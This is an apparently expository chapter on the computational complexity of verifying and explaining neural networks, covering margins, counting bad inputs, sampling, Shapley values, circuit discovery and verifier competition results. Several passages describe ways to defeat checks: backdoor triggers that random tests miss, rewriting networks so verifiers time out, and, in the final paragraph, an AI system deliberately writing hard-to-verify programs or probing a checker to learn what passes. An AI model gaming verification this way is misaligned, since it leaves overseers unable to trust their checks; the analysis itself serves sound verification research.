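Allowing a small margin of error removes the obstacle that Tarski's open question poses for networks with smooth units such as sigmoids. Suppose a network's output must stay below 5, and we choose a margin of 0.01. The verifier must report a fault if some input gives 4.99 or more, and no fault if every output is below 4.98. If the highest output lies between these values, either answer is acceptable. A report of no fault therefore guarantees that the output stays below 5, but the verifier may reject a network that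 meets the requirement and comes close to 5.

We can meet these requirements by testing a grid of inputs. Suppose each coordinate of the input lies between 0 and 1, and changing every coordinate by up to h changes the output by at most 10h. If grid points are 0.0005 apart, every input has a grid point within 0.00025 in each coordinate, and the outputs at the two differ by at most 0.0025. We compute the output at each grid point to within another 0.0025 and report a fault if any result is 4.985 or more. If some input gives at least 4.99, a nearby grid point gives at least 4.9875, which we compute as at least 4.985, so we report a fault. If every output is below 4.98, every result is below 4.9825, and we report no fault. Approximate values of the sigmoid are enough, so we don't need to answer Tarski's question.

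This takes about 4 million tests for a network with two inputs, but about 10³³⁰ for one with 100 inputs. Cleverer methods can't avoid such growth in the worst case, unless P equals NP. The earlier single-output network for a 3-SAT formula with n variables shows why. It adds up the distance of each input from ½, subtracts ReLU(1 − number of true items) for each clause, and reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. If the formula has no solution, the output doesn't even come close. Let r be the total distance of the inputs from the nearest 0 or 1. The sum over variables is then n/2 − r. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 gives a true-or-false setting, which must make some clause false. Before the rounding, the three items in that clause added up to at most r (assuming they involve different variables), so the clause subtracts at least 1 − r. The output is therefore at most

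(n/2 − r) − (1 − r) = n/2 − 1

For 100 variables, the network's highest output is either 50 or at most 49. A verifier with a margin of 0.1 can distinguish these two cases, so it can solve 3-SAT.

The gap also makes it possible to replace the ReLU units with smooth ones. The function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k differs from ReLU(z) by at most 0.7/k. With k = 10,000 and 400 clauses, replacing all 600 units changes the output by less than 0.05, which is too little to close a gap of 1. *Iterated Narrow Networks* uses such approximations to prove that verification with a margin is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and nearly all other common activation functions, even when no layer has more than six units.

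The earlier results on repeated networks showed that a margin doesn't lower the worst-case difficulty for ReLU networks that run in a loop. For smooth networks with a step limit written in binary, the exact difficulty is still unknown. Each repetition can multiply the previous error, so a proof along these lines would need a number of digits proportional to the number of steps, and there may be 10²⁰ steps.

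### Counting the bad inputs

A verdict of "faulty" does not distinguish a network that fails on one input from one that fails on half of them. An engineer may prefer to know what share of inputs the network fails on. If the inputs take finitely many values, one can in principle count the failures.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting a network's bad inputs is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting how many short proofs a yes-answer has. The proof reduces counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula to this problem. If every input value must be 0 or 1, the network that encodes a formula has exactly one bad input for each solution, so counting the bad inputs also counts the solutions.

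Counting bad inputs is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because the count shows whether there are any. It is probably much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program with access to a #P counter could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including whether a network has a backdoor.

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm from the same 2023 work that computes bounds on the count in a fraction of the time an exact count takes. The bounds are correct with a chosen probability.

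### Sampling

The simplest estimate comes from running the system on random inputs. If a share p of the inputs are bad, the chance that n independent samples all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random samples all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if n samples all pass, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For a million samples, that bound is about 3 in a million. The faulty driving controller accelerates wrongly on one six-hundredth of the cases its requirement covers, so about 1,800 random tests of those cases would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

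The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs it has. The method works equally well for a controller with two units and for a language model, provided that someone can judge each output. Random tests are also harder for a system to prepare for. A system that knows the test questions in advance can behave well on those alone. If the tester instead draws 1,000 inputs at random after the system is fixed, a system that misbehaves on 1 per cent of inputs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing.

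The confidence level describes the test, not any one network. A system with a failure rate of 3/n still has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, so a pass is then weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even a failure rate of 3 in a million would mean 300 failures a day for a service that answers 100 million requests daily.

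A deliberate trigger is a more serious problem. Suppose a backdoor opens at just one of the 5 × 10²¹ settings of a nine-pixel patch. The chance that a million images with random pixels include the trigger is about 2 in 10¹⁶. The tester correctly concludes that the failure rate on such images is below 3 in a million, but an attacker can make the network fail every time by adding the trigger to the image.

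The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Suppose the faulty controller drives in a car park, where the nearest obstacle is often 9 to 10 metres away and the car moves at under 1 metre per second. All the controller's failures lie in these ranges. If distance and speed are spread evenly over them, the controller fails in half of cases, compared with one in 600 over the whole region, while on a motorway it might never fail.

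### Coin flips and undecidability

Random testing takes little compute, which raises the question of whether a randomised checker could do what no ordinary algorithm can. Suppose such a checker decides whether programs ever open the safe. For every program, it gives the right answer with probability at least ⅔, though it may sometimes run forever.

We can turn a randomized checker that is right with probability at least ⅔ on every program into an ordinary algorithm that is always right. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we run the checker for k steps on each of the 2ᵏ possible sequences of k coin flips. We stop when more than half of the sequences give the same answer, "safe" or "unsafe", and return that answer. If the program is safe, the share of "safe" answers approaches at least ⅔ as k grows, so it eventually passes ½, while the share of "unsafe" answers never exceeds ⅓. The same reasoning works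 for unsafe programs.

This algorithm would decide a question that no algorithm can decide, so the randomised checker can't exist. The argument applies to every undecidable question and to any probability above ½. It also applies to one-sided checks. If a procedure accepted every safe program with probability above ½ and every unsafe one with probability at most ½, we could confirm that a program is safe by waiting for the share of acceptances to pass ½. No procedure can do this for every safe program.

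Converting a randomised algorithm into a deterministic one by trying every sequence of coin flips is slow, because 100 flips give 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. Randomness may therefore save time on questions that are already decidable. But most theorists expect that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems, such as finding bad inputs to ReLU networks.

The theorem concerns checkers that are probably right about each program. It does not rule out a checker that is right about most programs, and Pérez-Acle's short test runs were right about most random programs. But an opponent would look for the programs that such a checker gets wrong.

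## Is explaining a network easier than verifying it?

Relaxations and random tests can show that a network meets a requirement without showing how it does so. People might instead be able to work out what a network is doing and then judge whether it is safe, as they might with a short program. People affected by a model's decisions also want reasons for them. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) starts from cases such as a refused loan, and notes that rules including the EU's AI Act now call for explanations of automated decisions.

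"Understanding" has no agreed formal definition, so complexity theorists study precise questions that an explanation would answer. For neural networks, many of these questions are at least as hard as verification.

### Three questions about a refused loan

Suppose a bank gives applicants 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings, 2 for a clean payment record and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant has savings and a home, but no steady job and some missed payments. She scores 3, and the bank refuses the loan. She could ask for three kinds of explanation:

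- The smallest change is the fewest features she would have to alter to flip the decision. Here it is one, since a steady job would raise her score to 6.
- A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision, whatever the others are. The smallest one here is "no steady job and missed payments", because the other two features add up to only 3 points. Neither fact is enough alone.
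- The completion count is the number of ways to fill in the remaining features that keep the decision. If we fix only "no steady job", there are eight ways to fill in the other three features, and seven of them lead to a refusal.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard these questions are to answer for three types of model with yes-or-no inputs. The first is a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the bank does. The second is a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams. The third is a ReLU network with hidden layers.

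| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a perceptron, we can rank the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision. Altering the top features gives the smallest change that flips the decision, and fixing the top features gives the smallest sufficient reason. Counting is harder because we have to count the combinations of weights that stay below a threshold. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can do this with a table. With 100 features worth at most 10 points each, no total exceeds 1,000, so the computer can go through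 the features one by one and record how many combinations give each total. The table becomes too large when the weights have many digits, although an efficient algorithm can still approximate the count. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues show that neither small weights nor approximation helps in general.

Checking a proposed sufficient reason for a network's decision is a verification problem. We fix the chosen features, let the others vary, and ask whether any input changes the decision. Finding the smallest reason adds a search over sets of features, which puts the problem in the same complexity class as looking for a backdoor trigger. This kind of explanation can't replace verification because every step of it requires verification.

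Barceló and colleagues conclude that their results agree with the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Neither of the two simpler types is easier to explain than the other on every question. They also use a finer analysis to show that, under an unproved assumption about parameterized complexity classes, finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with 6.

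"Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity" doesn't claim to capture what makes a model understandable to people. Three of its four questions are computationally easy to answer for decision diagrams, but nobody could read a diagram with a million nodes.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason has to hold for every way of filling in the other features, which is often more than people need. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) require only that the decision stays the same with at least a given probability when the other features are random. At a threshold of 0.8, "no steady job" alone explains the bank's refusal, because the decision holds in seven cases out of eight.

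An explanation can be shorter if its features only have to preserve the network's output with a given probability, but finding the shortest one is harder. For any threshold of at least ½ and below 1, the problem is NP^PP-complete for logical circuits, which ReLU networks can imitate. It combines a search over sets of features with a count, for each set, of the inputs that give the same output.

Sampling can replace the count if we must accept sets that keep the decision with probability at least 0.9, must reject those below 0.8, and may do either in between. About 900 random completions are then enough to judge one set with 99 per cent confidence. Finding a small set remains hard, however. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed positive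 number. Returning all d features is always within a factor d, so no efficient method can guarantee much better than that.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends such results to ReLU networks with continuous inputs. When a reason must always hold, even finding a set of features whose size is within a factor slightly smaller than √n of the minimum is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, where n is the number of features.

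### One decision or the whole model

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found that explaining a model's overall behaviour is harder than explaining a single decision when the model is a perceptron, but not when it is a decision tree or neural network. For overall behaviour, they studied global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the decision for every input.

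Any global set must include every feature that can flip the decision by itself for some applicant. These features are enough, because if two applicants agree on all of them, we can turn one into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time without flipping the decision. There is therefore exactly one smallest global set, and a verifier can find it with one query per feature.

| Smallest sufficient reason for | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
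|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every decision | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The opposite is true of perceptrons because of the arithmetic on their weights. In the bank's system, owning a home is worth 1 point, so it matters only to an applicant who has exactly 4 points from the other features. Savings and a clean record give 4 points, so owning a home does matter. When the weights have many digits, deciding whether some combination of features adds up to exactly the required total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

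The global answer may also be uninformative. Each of the bank's four features affects the decision for at least one applicant, so the smallest global set contains all four.

A single decision can have many smallest reasons. An applicant with none of the four features has four such reasons, each consisting of two missing features. If a bank instead required at least 16 of 30 equally weighted features, an applicant with all 30 would have about 145 million smallest reasons for her approval. The bank could give whichever of these correct explanations it preferred.

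### Models designed to be interpretable

Additive models, including the neural ones described earlier, score a loan applicant with a sum such as f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …. Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that these models are often, but not always, easier to explain than ordinary networks.

If each feature has only a few possible values, such as ten income bands, a computer can list every component's outputs. The model then works like the bank's points system, so finding the smallest change or the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time, even if the components are neural networks.

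With continuous features, a computer has to find the largest and smallest output of each component, which is intractable when the components are neural networks. Checking a sufficient reason is then coNP-complete and finding the smallest change is NP-complete, as they are for an ordinary network. The additive structure helps only with finding the smallest sufficient reason, which takes a polynomial number of verifier queries rather than what is probably an exponential number. If the components are cubic splines (smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces), all three problems take polynomial time.

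Bassan and colleagues suggest grouping values into bands as a practical remedy. An ordinary computer can also try every value of each feature separately, as it can for any one-input network. The hardness results for neural additive models therefore matter less in practice than those for networks that mix their inputs.

### Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each feature a number that represents its share of the credit for a decision. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Let v(S) be the probability of the model's decision when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are random. Feature i's Shapley value is

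φᵢ = the average of v(S and i) − v(S) over all orders of the features

where S contains the features that come before i in the order.

The refused applicant's missing job gets 0.36, her missed payments 0.28, her savings −0.14 and her home −0.06. These add up to 0.44, the difference between 1, for her refusal, and 9/16, the share of all possible feature combinations that the bank refuses.

Shapley values are hard to compute because they always add up in this way. Calculating them all would reveal how many inputs the model accepts, so the task is at least as hard as counting those inputs. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute and develops provable bounds on them for neural networks. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same property to prove that one variant is NP-hard to compute for recurrent ReLU networks.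 The values would show whether such a network accepts any sequence of a given length, which is itself NP-hard to determine.

Explaining a score can be much easier than explaining a decision. In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value for the score is its own contribution minus its average contribution. The applicant has no job, which contributes 0 points against an average of 1.5, so the feature's value is −1.5. Bassan and colleagues prove that this formula no longer works when the model turns the score into a yes or no, and that computing the Shapley value becomes #P-complete even for additive models with few possible values per feature.

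Estimating a feature's Shapley value takes little computation. One can draw a random order and a random completion, run the model with and without the applicant's value for the feature, and average the differences over many draws. About 3,000 such pairs of runs bring the error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however many features there are. That is enough to show that the missing job counted against the applicant and that the home counted slightly in her favour. Finding the sign of a Shapley value closer to zero would take more samples.

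### Finding the circuit

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's internal workings rather than its inputs. Much of this work is circuit discovery, the search for a small subnetwork that accounts for a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the network's output when every other unit is set to zero.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) classified the main versions of this search in ReLU networks. In the table, "given inputs" means one input or a finite list of them.

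| Task | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most k units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that the output survives the loss of any k units from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find units that respond to one set of examples and not another | Polynomial time | Open |
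| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

Finding small sufficient circuits remains hard even when the network has few layers and the circuit is small. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, including algorithms that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest circuit and randomised algorithms that are usually right. The survival check is easier if the given set is small, since a set of 20 units has about a million subsets to try.

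A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks that output, but it may be far from the smallest circuit because it can also contain many useless units. To find one, we put the units in a line and look for a point where removing one more breaks the output. Such a point exists because removing no units preserves the output and removing all of them breaks it. We can find it by binary search, first removing half the units, then a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. This takes about 20 tests for a network with a million units.

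Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of existing tools. A method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why it often finds something interesting and why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

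A small circuit can still be one explanation among several. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its six units equal 1. The output always equals x₂. One unit computes x₂, so it is a sufficient circuit by itself. Another sufficient circuit combines a unit that computes x₁ with a unit that checks whether x₁ and x₂ differ. Both circuits give the right output on every input, and neither would if we removed a unit, but they describe different mechanisms.

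*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tried to count such alternatives in small networks trained to compute logic gates. Even there, the researchers had too many combinations to check, so they skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network. Their counts are therefore lower bounds.

### Explanations that are good enough

These results don't rule out useful explanations that aren't the best possible. For example, to find a fairly short sufficient reason, we can start with all the features and go through them one at a time, dropping each feature if a verifier shows that the remaining ones still settle the decision. This takes one query per feature. No feature can be dropped from the final set, though a smaller sufficient reason may exist.

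The same method works for circuits. Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of deciding what to drop. One tested the shrinking circuit on sampled inputs. The other used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit's output stayed close to the network's for all small changes to a set of images. For the proof, they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input.

On four image datasets, sampling took less than half a second on average, but only 10 to 47 per cent of the circuits it found stayed faithful under all the small changes. All of the verified circuits stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters on a dataset of small photographs, compared with 16 for the sampled circuits. Verification took between 3 and 50 minutes on average. It works only for networks small enough for current verifiers, so explanations with guarantees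 face the same limits of scale as verification.

An explanation can also help with verification. Suppose a network with 300 undecided units must keep its output below 5, and a researcher suspects that a circuit of 12 units produces nearly all of that output. A verifier can prove that the circuit's output never exceeds 4.5 by solving at most 4,096 linear programmes. If a fast relaxation then shows that the other units never add more than 0.4, the network's output is at most 4.9. Without the explanation, the verifier might have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns.

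The researcher's guess doesn't need to be reliable, because a wrong guess makes one of the two proofs fail instead of producing a false guarantee. The proof for the toy driving controller was similar, and it didn't need to be split into cases because we knew what each unit measured.

The hard part is bounding the remaining units. If many of them cancel each other out, a fast relaxation may be too loose to show that they contribute little. As noted earlier, some correct networks probably have no short proof of correctness. Those networks would also have no helpful explanation of this kind, because an explanation that led quickly to a proof would itself be a short proof.

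## Why do verification tools work despite the worst case?

Some correct networks probably have no short proof of correctness, but engineers may rarely encounter such networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest whose main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The tools had an average of about two minutes and twenty seconds per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent.

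### Branch and bound

The best tools in the contest use a method called branch and bound. It divides the problem into cases and tries to dispose of each case as early as possible. A typical run has five steps:

1. Look for a violation by starting from a few inputs and repeatedly adjusting them to make the output worse. If this finds one, the run ends.
2. Compute the lowest and highest value that each unit's weighted sum can take over the allowed inputs.
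3. Mark as active or inactive every unit whose state these bounds fix.
4. Replace the undecided units with a relaxation and bound the output. If the bound meets the requirement, the run ends with a proof.
5. Otherwise, pick an undecided unit, split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive, and repeat the steps for each case.

Once the verifier has proved every case, the splits form the kind of proof tree described earlier.

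Consider the network

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose its output must stay below 2.5. Each sum can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, so both units are undecided. The triangle relaxation bounds the output by x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This doesn't prove the requirement, so we split on the left-hand unit.

- If it is inactive, only the right-hand unit contributes, and the output is at most 2. This case needs no further splitting.
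- If it is active, the relaxation still gives a bound of 3, so we split on the right-hand unit too. The output is then 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and both are at most 2.

The proof took three cases instead of four, because the bound closed one branch early.

Suppose a larger network has 1,000 units and the bounds fix 988 of them. The 12 undecided units leave at most 2¹² = 4,096 cases, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for all 1,000. At a thousandth of a second per case, the verifier would finish in about four seconds. If it can prove a branch after three splits, it skips the 512 cases below that branch. But if the bounds had left 60 units undecided and no branch could be proved early, a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 36 years.

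α,β-CROWN is fast largely because of how it computes bounds. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU function, so it can serve as the relaxation's lower edge. The tool adjusts the slope for each undecided unit to get the best final bound. A poor slope loosens the bound but can't make it wrong. The tool also uses multipliers to include the constraints from each split in the same calculation, so it doesn't have to solve a linear programme for every case. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the underlying library can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass on a graphics processor.

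Other tools search differently. Marabou 2.0 adds up how much a candidate solution violates the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of unit states that it has ruled out. For example, if it finds that no counterexample has unit 3 active and unit 7 inactive, it can skip a quarter of the remaining cases. When a network has only a few inputs, as collision-avoidance controllers do, some tools split the range of an input instead of the state of a unit.

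### What the competition shows

The contest has run every year since 2020. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related questions, and α,β-CROWN settled the most in the regular track, 2,575. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. Some of the 2026 results were:

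| What the tools had to check | Weights per network | Average time allowed | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance controllers give the required advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life behave as required | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes | 100% |
| Generated road images show a vehicle at the requested distance | 500,000–68 million | About 17 minutes | 95% |
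| Small changes to an image don't change its label, for three training methods | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 seconds | 84% |
| The same, for larger networks with 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |

In 2017, researchers tried the first ReLU verifier on 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks. Some verification questions about these networks took days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 questions, taking under two minutes on each.

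An overall figure of 94 per cent doesn't measure how often verification works in general. The people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, questions and time limits, and the benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. But some proposers remove the easiest questions. When the α,β-CROWN team built the 100-label benchmark, it left out images that a fast relaxation could already settle.

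A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple helps show how much depends on branching. It looks for a violation, tries two fast relaxations, and then stops without splitting any cases. It settled 1,551 questions, nearly half of the total. It found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner did, but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Most violations in the contest were therefore easy to find, while most proofs needed branching.

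The tools also contradict each other. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, the tool claiming a violation has to supply the input that causes it. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect answer and earns 10 for a correct one. In 2026 the organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose author traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's AI programming tool Claude Code, had none and came second overall. These counts can be too low, because a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation.

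Some of the disagreements come from rounding. In 2025 the organisers discovered that an input could break the requirement on one machine and meet it on another. They scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting inputs as violations if they fell short of breaking the requirement by up to a millionth. The tolerance raised NeuralSAT's errors from 5 to 17 and CORA's from 2 to 20, because each extra violation made a claimed proof count as an error. In 2026 the organisers stopped counting such near misses against tools that had claimed a proof, because a tool could otherwise lose points for correctly proving the exact requirement.

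### How large are the networks?

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an openly released language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. Manino and colleagues, who measure size in units rather than weights, report that the best tools can check robustness to small input changes for networks with more than a million units, but that networks with more than a few million units remain a challenge.

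Memory is one obstacle. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and the verifier must also store the coefficients of its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting the memory load between two graphics processors. Dividing the calculation cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, but on deeper networks it gave the loose bounds described earlier. Dividing only the stored weights and reassembling each layer just before use gave exactly the same bounds as one processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. With this method, the verifier also completed a proof for the larger of the two 100-label networks.

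During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and neither method divides them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested at most two processors, so their results don't show how well the approach would scale to hundreds.

The properties that tools have proved are also far narrower than what people want from a language model. The contest's closest equivalent is a set of 1,080 questions about two small text classifiers, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier, which has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, labels the list. The proposers generated variants of each sentence with typos, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the right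 label. A successful proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a rephrasing that lands outside the box has no guarantee.

The contest also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Each has two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and the proposers simplified them further to make verification feasible. They classify about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

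### Why ordinary cases are easier

Most questions in the contest concern a small region around one input, and many units stay either active or inactive throughout such a region. Suppose a unit in the first layer reads 784 pixel values with weights of average absolute value 0.05. If every pixel can change by up to 0.01, the unit's sum can change by at most 784 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.4. A unit whose sum is 2 on the original image therefore stays active throughout the region. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, the sum can change by about 4, and the unit becomes undecided, meaning it could be active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others.

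Some of these regions are very small. In one benchmark, tools check whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind guarantees the result for movements that small, but it does not cover a movement of a centimetre.

Training can also make networks easier to verify. In certified training, developers penalise a network for loose or unfavourable bounds as well as for wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained this way with recent methods. One labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0 per cent that no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel value would make the label wrong. When the allowed change was 8/255, a network with the same design labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly and was verified on 35.5 per cent.

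Even on these networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on about 5 per cent of 60,000 questions, despite having 1,000 seconds for each. A more accurate network can also be harder to certify. A wider version of the first network labelled more images correctly (85.4 per cent) but gave the worst result, with timeouts rising from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent and proofs falling to 60.3 per cent.

SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a true-or-false formula can be satisfied, show a similar pattern. They routinely handle formulas with millions of variables that come from checking computer chips. These formulas are highly structured, and fixing a few variables often determines thousands of others, much as one split can fix many units. Random formulas with several hundred variables and about 4.3 clauses per variable can be much harder. The contest includes 100 networks that encode random formulas with up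 to 100 variables, using a construction like the one in the hardness proof. Nobody has a complete theory of why SAT solvers or network verifiers do well on practical problems.

### Adding noise to the weights

Perhaps hard networks are hard to verify because their weights line up in an exact way that would never occur by accident. This explanation works for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes. The method can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that adding slight random noise to the numbers in any problem makes the expected time polynomial. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, averages the running time over the noise and then takes the worst case over problems.

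Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the explanation fails for network verification. An opponent first chooses a network. Every weight and constant q then becomes

clip(round(q + σZ))

where Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution and σ is the noise level. Rounding keeps a limited number of binary digits, and clipping keeps the result between −2 and 2. The input region and the requirement don't change.

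Suppose a verifier always gives the right answer and, whatever network the opponent chooses, its expected running time on the noisy version is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ. The theorem shows that randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most theorists think impossible. This is true even at a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden unit and weights between −1 and 1 before noise is added.

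The proof needs a network whose answer survives the noise. The earlier single-output network for a 3-SAT formula wouldn't do. One false clause lowers its highest output by only 1, while the total effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. Soltanalian instead uses a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. A network with four ReLU units per clause then has a highest output of

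(number of clauses − fewest clauses that must be false) / 3

With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 if it belongs to the other group. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 190, which leaves a margin of at least 10 in both cases. Noise at level 2⁻¹¹ changes the output by less than 6 on average, and the chance that it changes the right answer is below 1 in 10³². One could therefore add the noise and run the verifier to find out whether the formula has a solution.

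Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard, and the theorem doesn't cover every noise level. At σ = 0.01, the same estimate would allow the output to move by about 110, so the proof no longer works. The proof does show that almost every network near the constructed one is hard for the same reason, so hard networks aren't isolated points.

### Random programs and chosen ones

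Pérez-Acle found few hard cases among 2.2 million random programs, which seems to suggest the opposite. Only 1.6 per cent of the programs ever opened the safe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. It missed 2.9 per cent at 16 steps, 0.2 per cent at 32 steps, and none from 128 steps onwards.

Confidentiality was an exception. Even after 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs that kept the secret, nearly the same number as after 1,024 steps. A longer test can't remove this error, because all of these programs published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so the two outputs had different lengths no matter when the test stopped.

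The two studies are compatible because they examine different things. Pérez-Acle drew programs at random, whereas Soltanalian started from a network that encodes a hard formula. Neither population resembles trained networks. The competition is better evidence for those, though it covers networks of modest size whose developers mostly wanted them to pass.

It would be a mistake to rely on it when a developer wants to get a faulty network past the check. One contest benchmark uses a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning fixed units into undecided ones. For example, if a unit's sum z always lies between 2 and 6, the unit simply outputs z. The expression

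4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z)

also equals z, but both of its units are undecided. Its creators wanted harder test problems, but a dishonest supplier could use the same trick to make a verifier run out of time.

An opponent can only prevent a sound verifier from reaching a verdict. This gains the supplier nothing if the buyer rejects every network without a proof, but it works if the buyer accepts networks in which the verifier found no fault before the deadline. Strict rejection would also hurt honest suppliers, since the verifier would reach no verdict on 14 per cent of the questions about the wider image classifier.

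Even an honest supplier can end up with networks whose faults are hard to find. Suppose a company trains 100 networks, of which 10 are faulty, and the verifier finds the fault in 8 and times out on the other 2. If the company discards only the networks with known faults, the only faulty networks left are the 2 on which the verifier timed out. Repeating this over many rounds of training would select for faults that are hard to find.

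An AI system that writes programs could also deliberately write ones that are hard to verify. A system with access to the checker's code could easily write one of Pérez-Acle's programs, which do the opposite of what a checker predicts, because one short template works for every checker. A system without that access could still learn which programs pass by submitting many of them.

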